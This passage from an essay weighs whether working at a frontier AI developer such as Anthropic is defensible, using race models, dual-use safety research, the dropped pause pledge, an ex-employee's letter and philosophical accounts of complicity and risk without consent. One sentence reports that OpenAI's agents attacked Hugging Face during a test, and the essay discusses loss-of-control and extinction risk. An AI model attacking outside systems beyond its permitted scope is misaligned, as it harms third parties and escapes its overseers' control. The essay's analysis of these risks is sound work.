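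Several readers of Carlsmith's essay were unconvinced. One wrote that it reads like a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and that Carlsmith could do more good as a lobbyist or diplomat working for an international treaty. Carlsmith had partly anticipated this objection. He argued that restraint and safety research both matter, and that people can also work for restraint from inside a company, for instance by publishing evidence of danger. That reply doesn't establish that he would be more useful inside than outside, and he doesn't claim that it does. Much of his uncertainty came from the alternatives he was giving up, which he declined to discuss. If he does leave, he thinks the most likely reason will be that he could do better work elsewhere, rather than that it is wrong to work for a company developing advanced AI.

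## How taking part could make AI more dangerous

Carlsmith thinks Anthropic's good work outweighs its contribution to the AI race. People inside a company may find that contribution hard to see, because much of it consists of how others respond. For instance, a rival may hurry to catch up, or a regulator may decide that capable people are already handling the problem.

### How distrust produced new competitors

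Several leading AI companies exist because their founders did not trust others to build the technology. Shane Legg, who considered advanced AI the greatest risk to humanity this century, co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people almost certainly could not stop AI, so he would prefer that someone other than Google build it first. This reasoning is a short form of premises 1 and 2. Altman, Musk and several others founded OpenAI that December, and the email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against the company.

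Five years later Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and nine other employees left OpenAI to start Anthropic. Amodei explained in June 2026 that he left because there was no point in arguing with people he did not trust and whose vision he did not share (Mint, *'Why argue with someone you don't trust?'*). The founders told Vox that they wanted a company that put safety first from the start (*The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*). Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, founded xAI in 2023 because he distrusted both OpenAI and Google.

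Each founder may have been right about the company he distrusted, but he also gave that company another competitor. Google had a capable conversational model, LaMDA, before ChatGPT, but didn't release it to the public, partly because of concerns about safety and its own reputation. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red", and the company announced a rival product within about ten weeks. Anthropic had trained its first Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back for fear of starting a race, which OpenAI then started by releasing ChatGPT.

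Google might have become less cautious even without OpenAI, since Meta and several Chinese companies were also developing language models. New companies such as OpenAI therefore probably only brought the competition forward, perhaps by a few years. A single dominant developer would also have faced less scrutiny.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition among *n* teams could affect safety even when every team wants to avoid disaster. Each team has a random capability *c*, equally likely to take any value between 0 and *μ*. It then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* builds AI first and wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as intended.

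A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. The team does not care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking, so a team gains little by neglecting precautions when *μ* is high.

Suppose none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all choose the same safety level *s*. If one team reduces its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *se*, so the team gains *seε*/*μ*. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely, which is an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that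 no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each team tries to get ahead by choosing a safety level of one half. If their capabilities are 0.9 and 0.6, subtracting safety from capability gives scores of 0.4 and 0.1, and the more capable team wins with a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If both had taken full precautions, the scores would have been −0.1 and −0.4, and the same team would have won by the same margin with no risk of disaster.

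Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, *x*, and for teams that know everyone's. In the second case, the winner's safety depends on Δ, its lead over the second-best team. Safety levels in the table cannot exceed 1, and the formula in its top row gives zero risk once *μ* reaches *en*.

| What teams know | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
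| Nothing | *μ*/(*en*) | 1 − *μ*/(*en*) |
| Their own capability | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − *nμ*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) if *μ* < *en* − *e* + 1; otherwise (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/((*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/*e* | 1 − *μ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) if *μ* < *e*; otherwise the same plus (*μ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ) |

With *μ* = 1, these formulas give the following chances of disaster.

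| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |

Adding a third team raises the risk in every case in the table. When everyone's capability is public, the risk rises because the leader's average lead shrinks from 1/3 to 1/4. More teams can reduce the risk in one situation, when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

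In the model, less enmity between teams always reduces the risk, so the paper recommends building trust, joint projects and mergers. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model to include an agreement that the winner will share any enormous profits, which would give each team less reason to cut corners to win.

In the 2013 paper, all teams have the same enmity and none is inherently more careful than the others, but its rules can be used to work out how a careful newcomer would affect the race. Suppose two ordinary teams are joined by a third that they know will always take full precautions. With *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, the ordinary teams reduce their safety from 0.5 to about 0.48. The careful team wins only about 4 per cent of races, and the chance of disaster stays at almost exactly 50 per cent. If the newcomer instead competes as the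 others do, the risk rises to 67 per cent. To make this race safer, a careful company would have to be much more capable than its rivals, which is in effect what Anthropic has been trying to become.

The model also implies that a capabilities researcher does more harm at a company that is catching up than at one that is clearly ahead. Suppose everyone knows that the leader's capability is 0.9 and the runner-up's is 0.6. With *e* = 1, the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If the researcher adds 0.1 to the leader's capability, the chance falls to 60 per cent, but if she adds 0.1 to the runner-up's, it rises to 80 per cent.

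But the model doesn't include when advanced AI arrives, so it leaves out the harm she does by bringing dangerous AI closer. It also leaves out laws and agreements, and its teams choose their safety level once instead of reacting to each other over years. In the model, only the winner's finished AI can cause a disaster, whereas in reality OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) tries to correct this last omission with a model in which research itself creates a danger for everyone and companies can see one another's progress only after a delay.

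Later models differ on whether a large enough danger would make rivals stop. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the players race however large the catastrophe is. In a simplified version of the calculation, winning is worth *V*, losing is worth *L*, and a disaster of size *D* has probability *p* whoever wins. A player then compares *V* − *pD* with *L* − *pD*, so the disaster cancels out and doesn't affect the choice. This is the inevitability argument, and it fails if holding back would make the rival hold back too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a different model, by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance. In that model, a perpetual race is sustained when the risk is low but is impossible when it is high.

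Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain a slower pace. In the 2013 model, knowledge of capabilities increases the danger, but teams can use it only to decide how much safety to give up. Firms that are trying to slow down together need it to check whether the other is doing so. By publishing its perplexity scores, OpenAI could therefore increase the danger in a race without agreements but reduce it in a negotiation.

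### Safety research with other uses

A company's safety research can also speed up AI, even if nobody involved wants a race. The longest dispute about this concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, and colleagues there and at DeepMind published an influential version in 2017. They wanted AI systems to learn goals that people can recognise but cannot write as a formula.

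In early 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. OpenAI used the same approach for ChatGPT, whose success drew enormous investment into AI. Critics have therefore described RLHF as safety research that brought dangerous AI closer.

Christiano replied in January 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He still defended the work he had done on RLHF between 2017 and 2020, because more ambitious ways of supervising AI would need to build on it. He thought it had done little to speed up AI, since developers could have got nearly the same commercial benefit by training models to imitate good answers. He also argued that avoiding RLHF would have created an overhang, a stock of easy improvements that somebody would later have made all at once.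 But he did not think every advance in RLHF advanced alignment.

OpenAI's 2022 comparisons partly support him. Imitation alone produced much of the improvement, though human feedback added a lot more. His estimate of the commercial effect has been harder to defend since ChatGPT, because a modest improvement in usefulness can attract a lot of money if it turns a research model into a popular product. An overhang would have mattered less if researchers had used the extra years well.

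A more recent case involves constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022 to make models harmless with less human labelling. In July 2025 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI said it had trained its open-weight model Kimi K2 partly by having the model judge its own answers against written criteria. This let Moonshot extend reinforcement learning to tasks such as creative writing, which have no answer key. The method closely resembles constitutional AI, but its main purpose was to make the model more capable. Moonshot might well have thought of it without Anthropic's example.

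Tests for danger can also become targets for developers. In August 2024 OpenAI's Preparedness team, which looks for dangerous capabilities, helped produce SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. The team wanted it partly to measure how well models could act on their own. By 2025 developers were advertising their scores on it. OpenAI announced GPT-5 in August 2025 with a score of 74.9 per cent, and Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.5 that November with 80.9 per cent.

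These examples don't show that safety researchers should avoid everything useful. A simple model of Carlsmith's, used in *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), offers a better test. It compares a developer's *capability frontier*, the level of capability it has reached, with its *safety range*, the highest level it can handle safely. Research helps if it extends the safety range by more than it advances the frontier. By that test, work on RLHF might have been worthwhile in 2017 but harmful later, once the remaining improvements mostly made products more attractive.

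The same paper argues that racing leaves researchers less time with models at each level of capability, so they can expect to make less safety progress before the next level arrives. If competition cuts the time at some level from twelve months to eight, safety researchers have to work 50% faster to reach the same point. Using AI for safety research might make up for this, but an AI system that can do alignment research can probably do capabilities research too. Anthropic's 14-day wait exempts safety work, but Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides what counts as safety work rather than capabilities work.

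### The pledge to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind their capabilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

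Kaplan told TIME that stopping would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic publicly argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research at the frontier. It also said that a single company might be unable to provide some of the strongest safeguards, and that governments had been slower to act than it had hoped. It now publishes regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, and it separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

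This reasoning applies the shaping argument to a promise. A promise to pause matters most when rivals are close, because that is when a company has the most to lose by pausing, and the new policy gives Anthropic a way out in that situation. In the 2013 race model, when the teams' capabilities are public, the leader's level of safety is likewise proportional to its lead, so it falls as rivals catch up. OpenAI had already said in April 2025 that it might adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. When several companies have clauses like these, the others may be allowed to lapse if one does.

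*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that governments could face the same pressure, and that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they thought falling behind a rival would be worse.

A defender of the change can argue that removing the pledge was honest, because the company would not have kept it and it gave people false comfort. Anthropic also delayed its next model nine months later, even without the pledge. WPXI reports that Amodei will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on safety by January. The delay is evidence that the company still makes sacrifices, but Anthropic chose its timing and length, and Tech Trenches notes that it released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models during the same month. A voluntary delay gives outsiders much less to hold Anthropic to than the old policy did, because under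 that policy they could have pointed to a broken promise if the company had carried on without adequate safeguards.

### When staying ahead looks like altruism

Shaya Zarkesh thinks Anthropic made such compromises because its people care about others. He joined the company in October 2024, worked on training AI to use computers, and later led an internal research infrastructure team. About three months after resigning, he published an open letter, *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), dated 26 November 2026 and updated on 1 December. In it, he writes that he left partly because he "no longer felt confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed".

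He once shared the belief that Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good. He argues that if this is true, keeping the company ahead is altruistic, and giving up some safety principle to stay ahead becomes easier to justify. He noticed that the company seemed to need a strong reason before it would risk falling behind. By his account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, later planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable.

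Zarkesh gives two examples of safety policies that gave way to competition. One was the pledge to pause, which was removed. The other was Anthropic's decision to end zero data retention, which it reversed. Under zero data retention, an AI provider keeps no record of a business customer's exchanges with its models.

He gives Anthropic a good deal of credit. He is confident that Amodei cares immensely about the world, and he thinks the company attracts altruistic people. He praises its alignment research, its precedents for safety and transparency, its work on regulation and its efforts to warn the public. He also regards the embedded evaluators, the delayed training run and the transfer of researchers to safety as real sacrifices. He accepts that a competitive company can influence the rest of the industry.

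Even so, Zarkesh finds Anthropic's overall effect hard to justify. He believes it has sped up the race by advancing the frontier, by pushing OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement, and by helping Chinese developers through distillation (training one model on another's outputs). He is more worried that Anthropic's hostility towards its competitors and China has held back cooperation. The company justifies its speed by its distrust of others, which gives it a reason to keep distrusting them. Its employees also have a personal reason, because thinking better of OpenAI would mean asking whether their own work had done harm. Zarkesh says he did not see how much this had affected his own reasoning until he left.

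The earlier illustration of a careful company's value depends heavily on this judgement. In it, AI had a 60 per cent chance of going well if a rival won, and Anthropic's presence was worthwhile unless the added haste lowered the chance of a good outcome by more than 6.7 percentage points. If the rival's true figure is 75 per cent, the limit falls to 1.7 points. A modest error about OpenAI could therefore make Anthropic seem to reduce risk when it actually increases it.

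Zarkesh calls OpenAI's publication of its perplexity scores "a true olive branch", because the company disclosed closely guarded information without knowing whether anyone would reciprocate. He concedes that perplexity is only a rough guide to danger and that OpenAI may favour a measure that suits it. He fears that Anthropic will find a reasonable objection to every proposed way of pacing development and be unable to tell whether it is objecting because of competition.

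EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) reports the researcher's complaint that Amodei's November essay referred dismissively to OpenAI's disclosure. He argues that Anthropic cannot easily lead by example if it has alienated the companies it wants to influence, which directly challenges the idea of a race to the top. He now thinks he was "far too cynical" about Altman, although he says he had reasons at the time, since OpenAI seemed to him careless about some risks. According to ITHome, he wants Altman and Amodei to talk to each other more, and urges his former colleagues to meet more people from outside the company. Faisal (2026) notes in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* that Anthropic declined to comment.

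Other evidence supports his description of the company's outlook. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quotes Coxon as writing that Anthropic's staff "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". In the June interview that Mint reports, Amodei said the trustworthy companies should band together and leave the untrustworthy ones little choice but to adopt the same standards. Yet at least some people at Anthropic's rival OpenAI share its concern. Fortune (2026) reports that in September OpenAI's Pachocki called racing towards recursive self-improvement risky and supported both voluntary slowing and binding rules.

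Zarkesh's causal claims are harder to check. He gives no estimate of how much Anthropic accelerated anyone, and OpenAI had commercial reasons to automate its research even without pressure from Anthropic. He also has a motive to defend his decision to resign, as people who stay have to defend theirs. And distrust is sometimes justified. Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators and laws that bind every developer, including Anthropic, does not require him to trust Altman. But companies first have to agree on those rules, and in the 2013 race model, halving the enmity among three teams that know nothing of one another's capabilities cuts the chance of disaster from 67 to 33 per cent.

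### Whether safety staff reassure the public

When well-known safety researchers work at a careful AI company, the public and regulators may also conclude that someone responsible has the danger under control. In an October 2025 debate with Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, the AI safety commentator Liron Shapira accused Anthropic of making a problem that may be insoluble look manageable. He said that "if they're building AI, that makes it okay for anybody to build AI" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Miles thought Anthropic was well placed to work on safety but needed a different approach to government. He also thought it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence.

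The tobacco industry used scientific reputations in this way. In January 1954, American cigarette companies responded to evidence that smoking caused lung cancer by promising in hundreds of newspapers to fund research under a scientist of unquestioned integrity. They chose Clarence Cook Little, a geneticist who had once run the country's main cancer charity. For years he said that nobody had proved the link, and his reputation helped the companies present the question as open.

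Unlike Little, many AI safety researchers publicly say their employer's product could be deadly. Hubinger and Marks made Coxon's warning more alarming by supporting it while still working at Anthropic, and Marks added that senior employees tend to be the most concerned. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about dangers of AI development* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

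Others are suspicious of such warnings. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of spreading fear so that regulation would favour Anthropic. Albergotti thought Clark and Amodei were sincere.

WPXI reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion in November 2026 in the largest share offering on record, about ten weeks after one of its research leaders had said AI could kill everyone. Investors may have bought the shares because they expected high profits or doubted the danger, so the sale is weak evidence that safety staff reassured them. Nobody appears to have measured how much less a government regulates a company because it trusts the researchers who work there.

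Whether these researchers make AI more dangerous by taking part probably depends on what they say and who hears it. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose milder words for the press than in private. A safety researcher who does the same lends her reputation to the company while withholding information that would help people decide how much to rely on the company.

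## Can taking part be wrong even if it changes nothing?

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, told the New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". Fortune (2023) reports that he regretted his life's work because of how people could misuse AI. The San Juan Daily Star, which carried the interview, says more mildly that a part of him regretted it.

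The excuse is historically plausible, because several people independently worked out backpropagation, the method of training neural networks that Hinton helped make famous in 1986. But for much of the time he worked on neural networks, few researchers believed in them, so the field might have moved more slowly without him. Even if it would have moved just as fast, that clears him only if premise 3 is true and people should judge an act by the difference it makes.

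### George and the weapons laboratory

The philosopher Bernard Williams described the best-known case of this kind in *Utilitarianism* (1973), a book in which J. J. C. Smart defended utilitarianism and Williams attacked it. Utilitarianism is the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. It is the main form of consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make acts right or wrong.

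In Williams's case, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will still be there if George refuses, and that the job will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and would pursue the research with more zeal. He is offering George the job partly because the other candidate alarms him.

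His argument contains both versions of premise 2, that George's refusal would prevent nothing and that his presence would slow the research. If the facts are as described, utilitarians must tell George to take the job, and Williams expects them to find the answer obvious.

In a companion case, a captain is about to have twenty villagers shot, but offers to free the others if Jim, a visiting botanist, shoots one of them himself. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. Consequentialists hold Jim as responsible for deaths he fails to prevent as for deaths he causes, an idea Williams calls *negative responsibility*. Williams objects that this ignores Pedro's role. Pedro has his own aims, and Jim's refusal gives him an opportunity to act on them but doesn't make him shoot.

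Williams also thinks people build their lives around commitments, such as George's opposition to chemical weapons. A utilitarian asks George to treat his commitment as one source of satisfaction among many, and to set it aside whenever other people's projects mean that doing so would produce more satisfaction overall. Williams finds this absurd, because George's actions would no longer come from his own convictions. He calls it an attack on George's *integrity*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) explains that he means wholeness rather than honesty, and that his main complaint is about the kind of reasoning utilitarians use. But Williams also thinks the utilitarian answer is wrong for George and probably right for Jim.

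A consequentialist can reply that George's commitment is itself a reason to take the job. If he wants a world without chemical weapons, he brings it slightly closer by keeping the zealot out of the laboratory.

Peter Railton gave a different kind of reply in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984). He treats consequentialism as a standard for judging acts, which people need not have in mind when they decide. People with firm commitments may do more good over a lifetime than people who are always calculating, so a consequentialist can be glad that George has scruples even if they lead him to the wrong choice in this case. Williams had already rejected compromises of this sort. He saw little force in calling George's refusal wrong while granting that it is good George is the kind of man who would refuse.

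Consequentialists also appeal to indirect effects, such as what the job would do to George's character and what example he would set. Williams thought neither could change the utilitarian answer, because George's guilt can't count for much if he has done nothing wrong by utilitarian standards, and hardly anyone would hear of his decision. Both effects could be much larger for a researcher at a frontier developer. Coxon's resignation post drew more than 100 million views within days. The job may affect a researcher's reasoning as well as her feelings. Zarkesh did not see how much Anthropic's distrust of its competitors had affected his reasoning until he left. If three years inside a company make a careful person less careful, she loses the advantage that justified her taking the job instead of someone else.

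Whether integrity counts against building advanced AI depends on what each researcher is committed to. Carlsmith, who thinks the benefits of superintelligence don't currently justify the risk of building it, has something like George's problem, but Amodei, who believes that companies can build it safely, doesn't. An engineer whose lifelong ambition is to create superintelligence could even appeal to integrity as a reason to go ahead. Williams's argument can explain why a particular person should not do this work, but it doesn't show that the work is wrong.

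### Harm that people do together

Derek Parfit's objection to premise 3 applies whatever a person's commitments are. In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, Parfit (1984) imagined two people who shoot a man at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed him, so neither shooter makes a difference. If an act is wrong only when it makes a difference, neither has done wrong, which Parfit found absurd. He concluded that an act may be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it harms nobody by itself.

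Parfit did not think that people should claim an equal share of whatever their group achieves. Suppose four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save 100 trapped miners. Three are in place, and a woman could be the fourth, but another volunteer will step in if she doesn't. Elsewhere she could save ten other people on her own. If she counts an equal share of the rescue, she can claim 25 lives by joining it. But the miners will live either way, so Parfit would have her save the ten. By the same reasoning, a safety researcher shouldn't join a well-staffed team at a famous company for a share in its success if she would do more good somewhere else.

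Ben Eggleston argued in *Does Participation Matter?* (2003) that Parfit treats the two cases inconsistently. If merely belonging to a group can count against the killers, it is hard to see why it should not matter for the people on the platform.

Parfit's idea is also awkward to apply to people who can be replaced. He held responsible the smallest group of people who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. Suppose 5,000 researchers are building a dangerous system, and 20,000 equally qualified people are waiting to take over. If the 5,000 all left, the others would finish the work, so by this test the 5,000 are not responsible even as a group. The responsible group would have to include the 20,000, who have done nothing. It seems perverse that people become less responsible for a dangerous project as more people become willing to join it. The problem is less serious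 in practice, because the real field has far fewer qualified people in reserve and a mass departure would slow it.

Parfit later gave up the argument. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he wrote that the mistake had been his and that "we never need to appeal to these effects". He also distinguished whether an act is in fact right from whether it is right given what the person believes. That distinction suggests another way to condemn the two killers. Neither could be certain that the other would fire and hit, so each took a large risk of causing a death that would not otherwise have happened. An AI researcher who isn't certain that somebody else would do her work takes the same kind of risk, though usually a much smaller one.

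Under Christopher Kutz's *complicity principle*, people are accountable for a harm or wrong in which they intentionally participate, whatever difference they make. In *Complicity* (2000), he discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945. Thousands of airmen took part, and the city would have burned even if any one crew had stayed behind. Kutz still holds each airman accountable, because each meant to do his part in a shared effort. A reserve crew's willingness to fly doesn't excuse the crews that flew, though the reserve crew would have been accountable if it had flown.

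The comparison with AI is imperfect, because the airmen meant to bomb a city and nobody at a frontier developer means to cause a catastrophe. But the staff of these companies do mean to build extremely capable systems together, and many of them believe that this exposes everyone to a serious risk. If exposing people to that risk is wrong, they are accountable for it under Kutz's principle. The principle is harder to apply to a safety researcher who joined to change what the company does, because she takes part in the shared project but her own aim may conflict with it.

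### Degrees of complicity

Chiara Lepora, of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin offer a way of grading such cases. They were thinking of people such as aid workers who have to deal with militias. *On complicity and compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2017) defines complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that somebody else commits. People who carry out a wrong jointly are more than complicit, since each is fully responsible for it. People whose involvement contributes nothing, such as those who pardon a wrong long afterwards, are less than complicit.

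The blogger georgia15, in *Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin. On Complicity and Compromise (2013)*, copies out the four things on which they think blame depends. These are how bad the main wrong is, how responsible the contributor is for her own act, how much she contributes, and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a reader's summary of the book, gives their formula:

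blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

A bank teller who hands over money at gunpoint contributes to a robbery but isn't responsible for doing so, and therefore bears no blame. Someone who contributes freely and knowingly can be to blame even without wanting the wrong to happen.

Responsibility in the formula depends on whether a person acts voluntarily, knows that she is contributing to something, and knows that it is wrong. This gives Hinton a better excuse than the one he used. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, recalls that Hinton had believed general AI was decades away. For most of his career he did not know how soon his work might become dangerous, whereas nobody who joins a frontier developer in 2026 can claim the same ignorance.

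The size of a contribution depends partly on its *centrality*. georgia15's notes define this as the proportion of ways the wrong could be committed, weighted by their probability, in which the contribution is essential. Suppose a company has a 60 per cent chance of reaching a dangerous level of capability through a training method that one researcher is developing, and a 40 per cent chance of reaching it some other way. The centrality of her method is 0.6. But if there is a 90 per cent chance that a colleague would otherwise have developed it, her own participation is essential in only 6 per cent of cases. Replaceability can therefore greatly reduce her contribution, but it doesn't affect the second half of the formula.

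All of this applies only if the company is doing something wrong. This comparison of three jobs assumes that it is wrong to build ever more capable models while nobody knows how to control superintelligence. The wrong is then equally bad in all three cases, but the other factors differ.

| Factor | Pretraining researcher | Safety researcher at the same company | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
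| Responsibility | High, since she chose the job and knows the warnings | High | High |
| Centrality | High for the task, lower for the person | Usually low, higher if her methods also make models more capable | Low, unless the company needs her approval to continue |
| Proximity | Her work goes directly into the model | One step away, or direct if she changes the training | Further away, since she tests what others built |
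| Reversibility | Low once others have learned the method | Varies with whether she publishes | Fairly high, since she can withdraw a favourable report |
| Frequency | Daily | Daily | Occasional, or daily if embedded in the company |
| Shared purpose | Usually high | Varies widely | Usually low |

On most of these factors, the pretraining researcher is the most complicit and the evaluator the least. But if a company will train its next model only if an evaluator approves, and she approves carelessly, she may contribute more than most of its engineers.

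Shared purpose can also make the safety researcher more to blame than the pretraining researcher. Suppose responsibility and badness are both 1. A reluctant pretraining researcher might score 0.5 for contribution and 0.2 for shared purpose, a total of 0.7. A safety researcher who very much wants her company to build superintelligence first might score only 0.1 for contribution but 0.8 for shared purpose, a total of 0.9. These numbers are invented, and the formula is more useful as a checklist than as a calculation. Nobody has an agreed scale for any of the factors, and, oddly, sharing the purpose of a trivial wrong adds as much blame as sharing the purpose of a terrible one.

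Lepora and Goodin (2015) also hold that a complicit act that is wrong in itself may still be the right thing to do if it is the only way to achieve a greater good. An outside evaluator meets this condition most easily, because nobody can examine an unreleased model without dealing with the company that owns it. A safety researcher meets it if her work concerns the training process, but perhaps not if she could do the same experiments on an open model. A pretraining researcher would have to show a benefit that depends on her making the next model more capable and that the world could not get more safely by waiting.

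### Who else the excuse would clear

"Somebody else would have done it" is not enough to excuse a pretraining researcher, because it would also excuse anyone else an organisation could replace, including, in most cases, a gang's driver or a fraudulent bank's accountant. The excuse would also get stronger as more people became willing to do wrong.

Defenders of the British slave trade argued in the 1790s that if Britain gave it up, France and other rivals would take it over, and Africans would be no better off. William Pitt, the prime minister, replied in 1792 that the evil would never end if every nation waited for the others. The defenders were partly right, since ships from other countries kept carrying captives across the Atlantic until the 1860s, long after Britain abolished its trade in 1807. But hardly anyone now thinks that this excuses a British captain who sailed in 1806. Britain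 also spent much of the period after abolition using treaties and its navy to make other countries stop, which it could not credibly have done while it was still trading in slaves itself.

An international court considered the excuse that others would have done it anyway in an extreme case. In July 1995 Dražen Erdemović, a soldier in the Bosnian Serb army, helped to shoot hundreds of unarmed men from Srebrenica. He said he would have been killed if he had refused. In 1997 the appeals judges of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal ruled by three votes to two that duress is not a complete defence for a soldier who kills innocent people. Antonio Cassese, one of the two dissenting judges, thought it could be if other soldiers would almost certainly have killed the same victims anyway. But even for Cassese, the fact that others would have done the shooting mattered only because Erdemović faced death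 if he refused.

Defenders of AI work can point out that these acts were plainly wrong in themselves and that training a language model isn't. The excuse is much stronger when the only objection to an act is its outcome. Suppose a clerk processes the paperwork for a road she thinks nobody should build. Filing papers wrongs no one, and if the road will go ahead without her, she has little reason to quit.

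The excuse also has some force when refusing would require a great personal sacrifice. George needs to support people who are sick and struggling, including himself. A researcher who would lose her right to live in a country if she resigned has a better excuse than a wealthy colleague. Even when replaceability doesn't make an act innocent, it can affect how much someone should sacrifice to avoid it. But the excuse always requires a real replacement, and a vague belief that somebody might do the work some day is not enough.

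Whether AI researchers are more like the clerk or the slave trader's crew therefore depends on whether building advanced AI wrongs anyone before a catastrophe happens. People who object that nobody consented to the risk think it does.

### Risk without consent

Lichtenberg reports that when Coxon resigned, he warned that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The complaint is that a few thousand people are exposing eight billion others to a risk of death without asking them. This complaint can be fair even if the harm never happens. Someone who plays Russian roulette with a sleeping stranger wrongs him even if the gun doesn't fire.

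But people impose small risks on strangers all the time, for example by driving, and nobody could live normally if each risk required consent. Sven Ove Hansson proposed a more workable rule in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). Everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but others may override it when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving roughly fits this rule, since pedestrians benefit from ambulances and deliveries, drivers need licences and insurance, and voters can change the speed limit.

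Frontier AI fits much less well. Many people would benefit from new medicines, but no insurer could compensate anybody after human extinction, and most of the world's people can't vote in the countries where the leading companies are based. The risk is also far larger if the worried insiders are right. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, which adds up to 0.15 per cent of the world's population over a decade. Hubinger estimates that AI has a more than 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within a decade, a risk almost 70 times as high.

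Builders can reply that holding back also endangers people who have not agreed to wait. About 60 million people die each year, many of them from diseases that advanced AI might help cure, and delay would leave people exposed to pandemics and other threats that the technology might help prevent.

A rough calculation shows how strong this reply is. If advanced AI ended all deaths as soon as it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay would result in 60 million deaths that AI would have prevented. To save as many lives, the delay would have to reduce the chance of everyone dying by 0.75 percentage points (60 million divided by eight billion). If AI prevented only a tenth of deaths, a reduction of 0.075 points would be enough.

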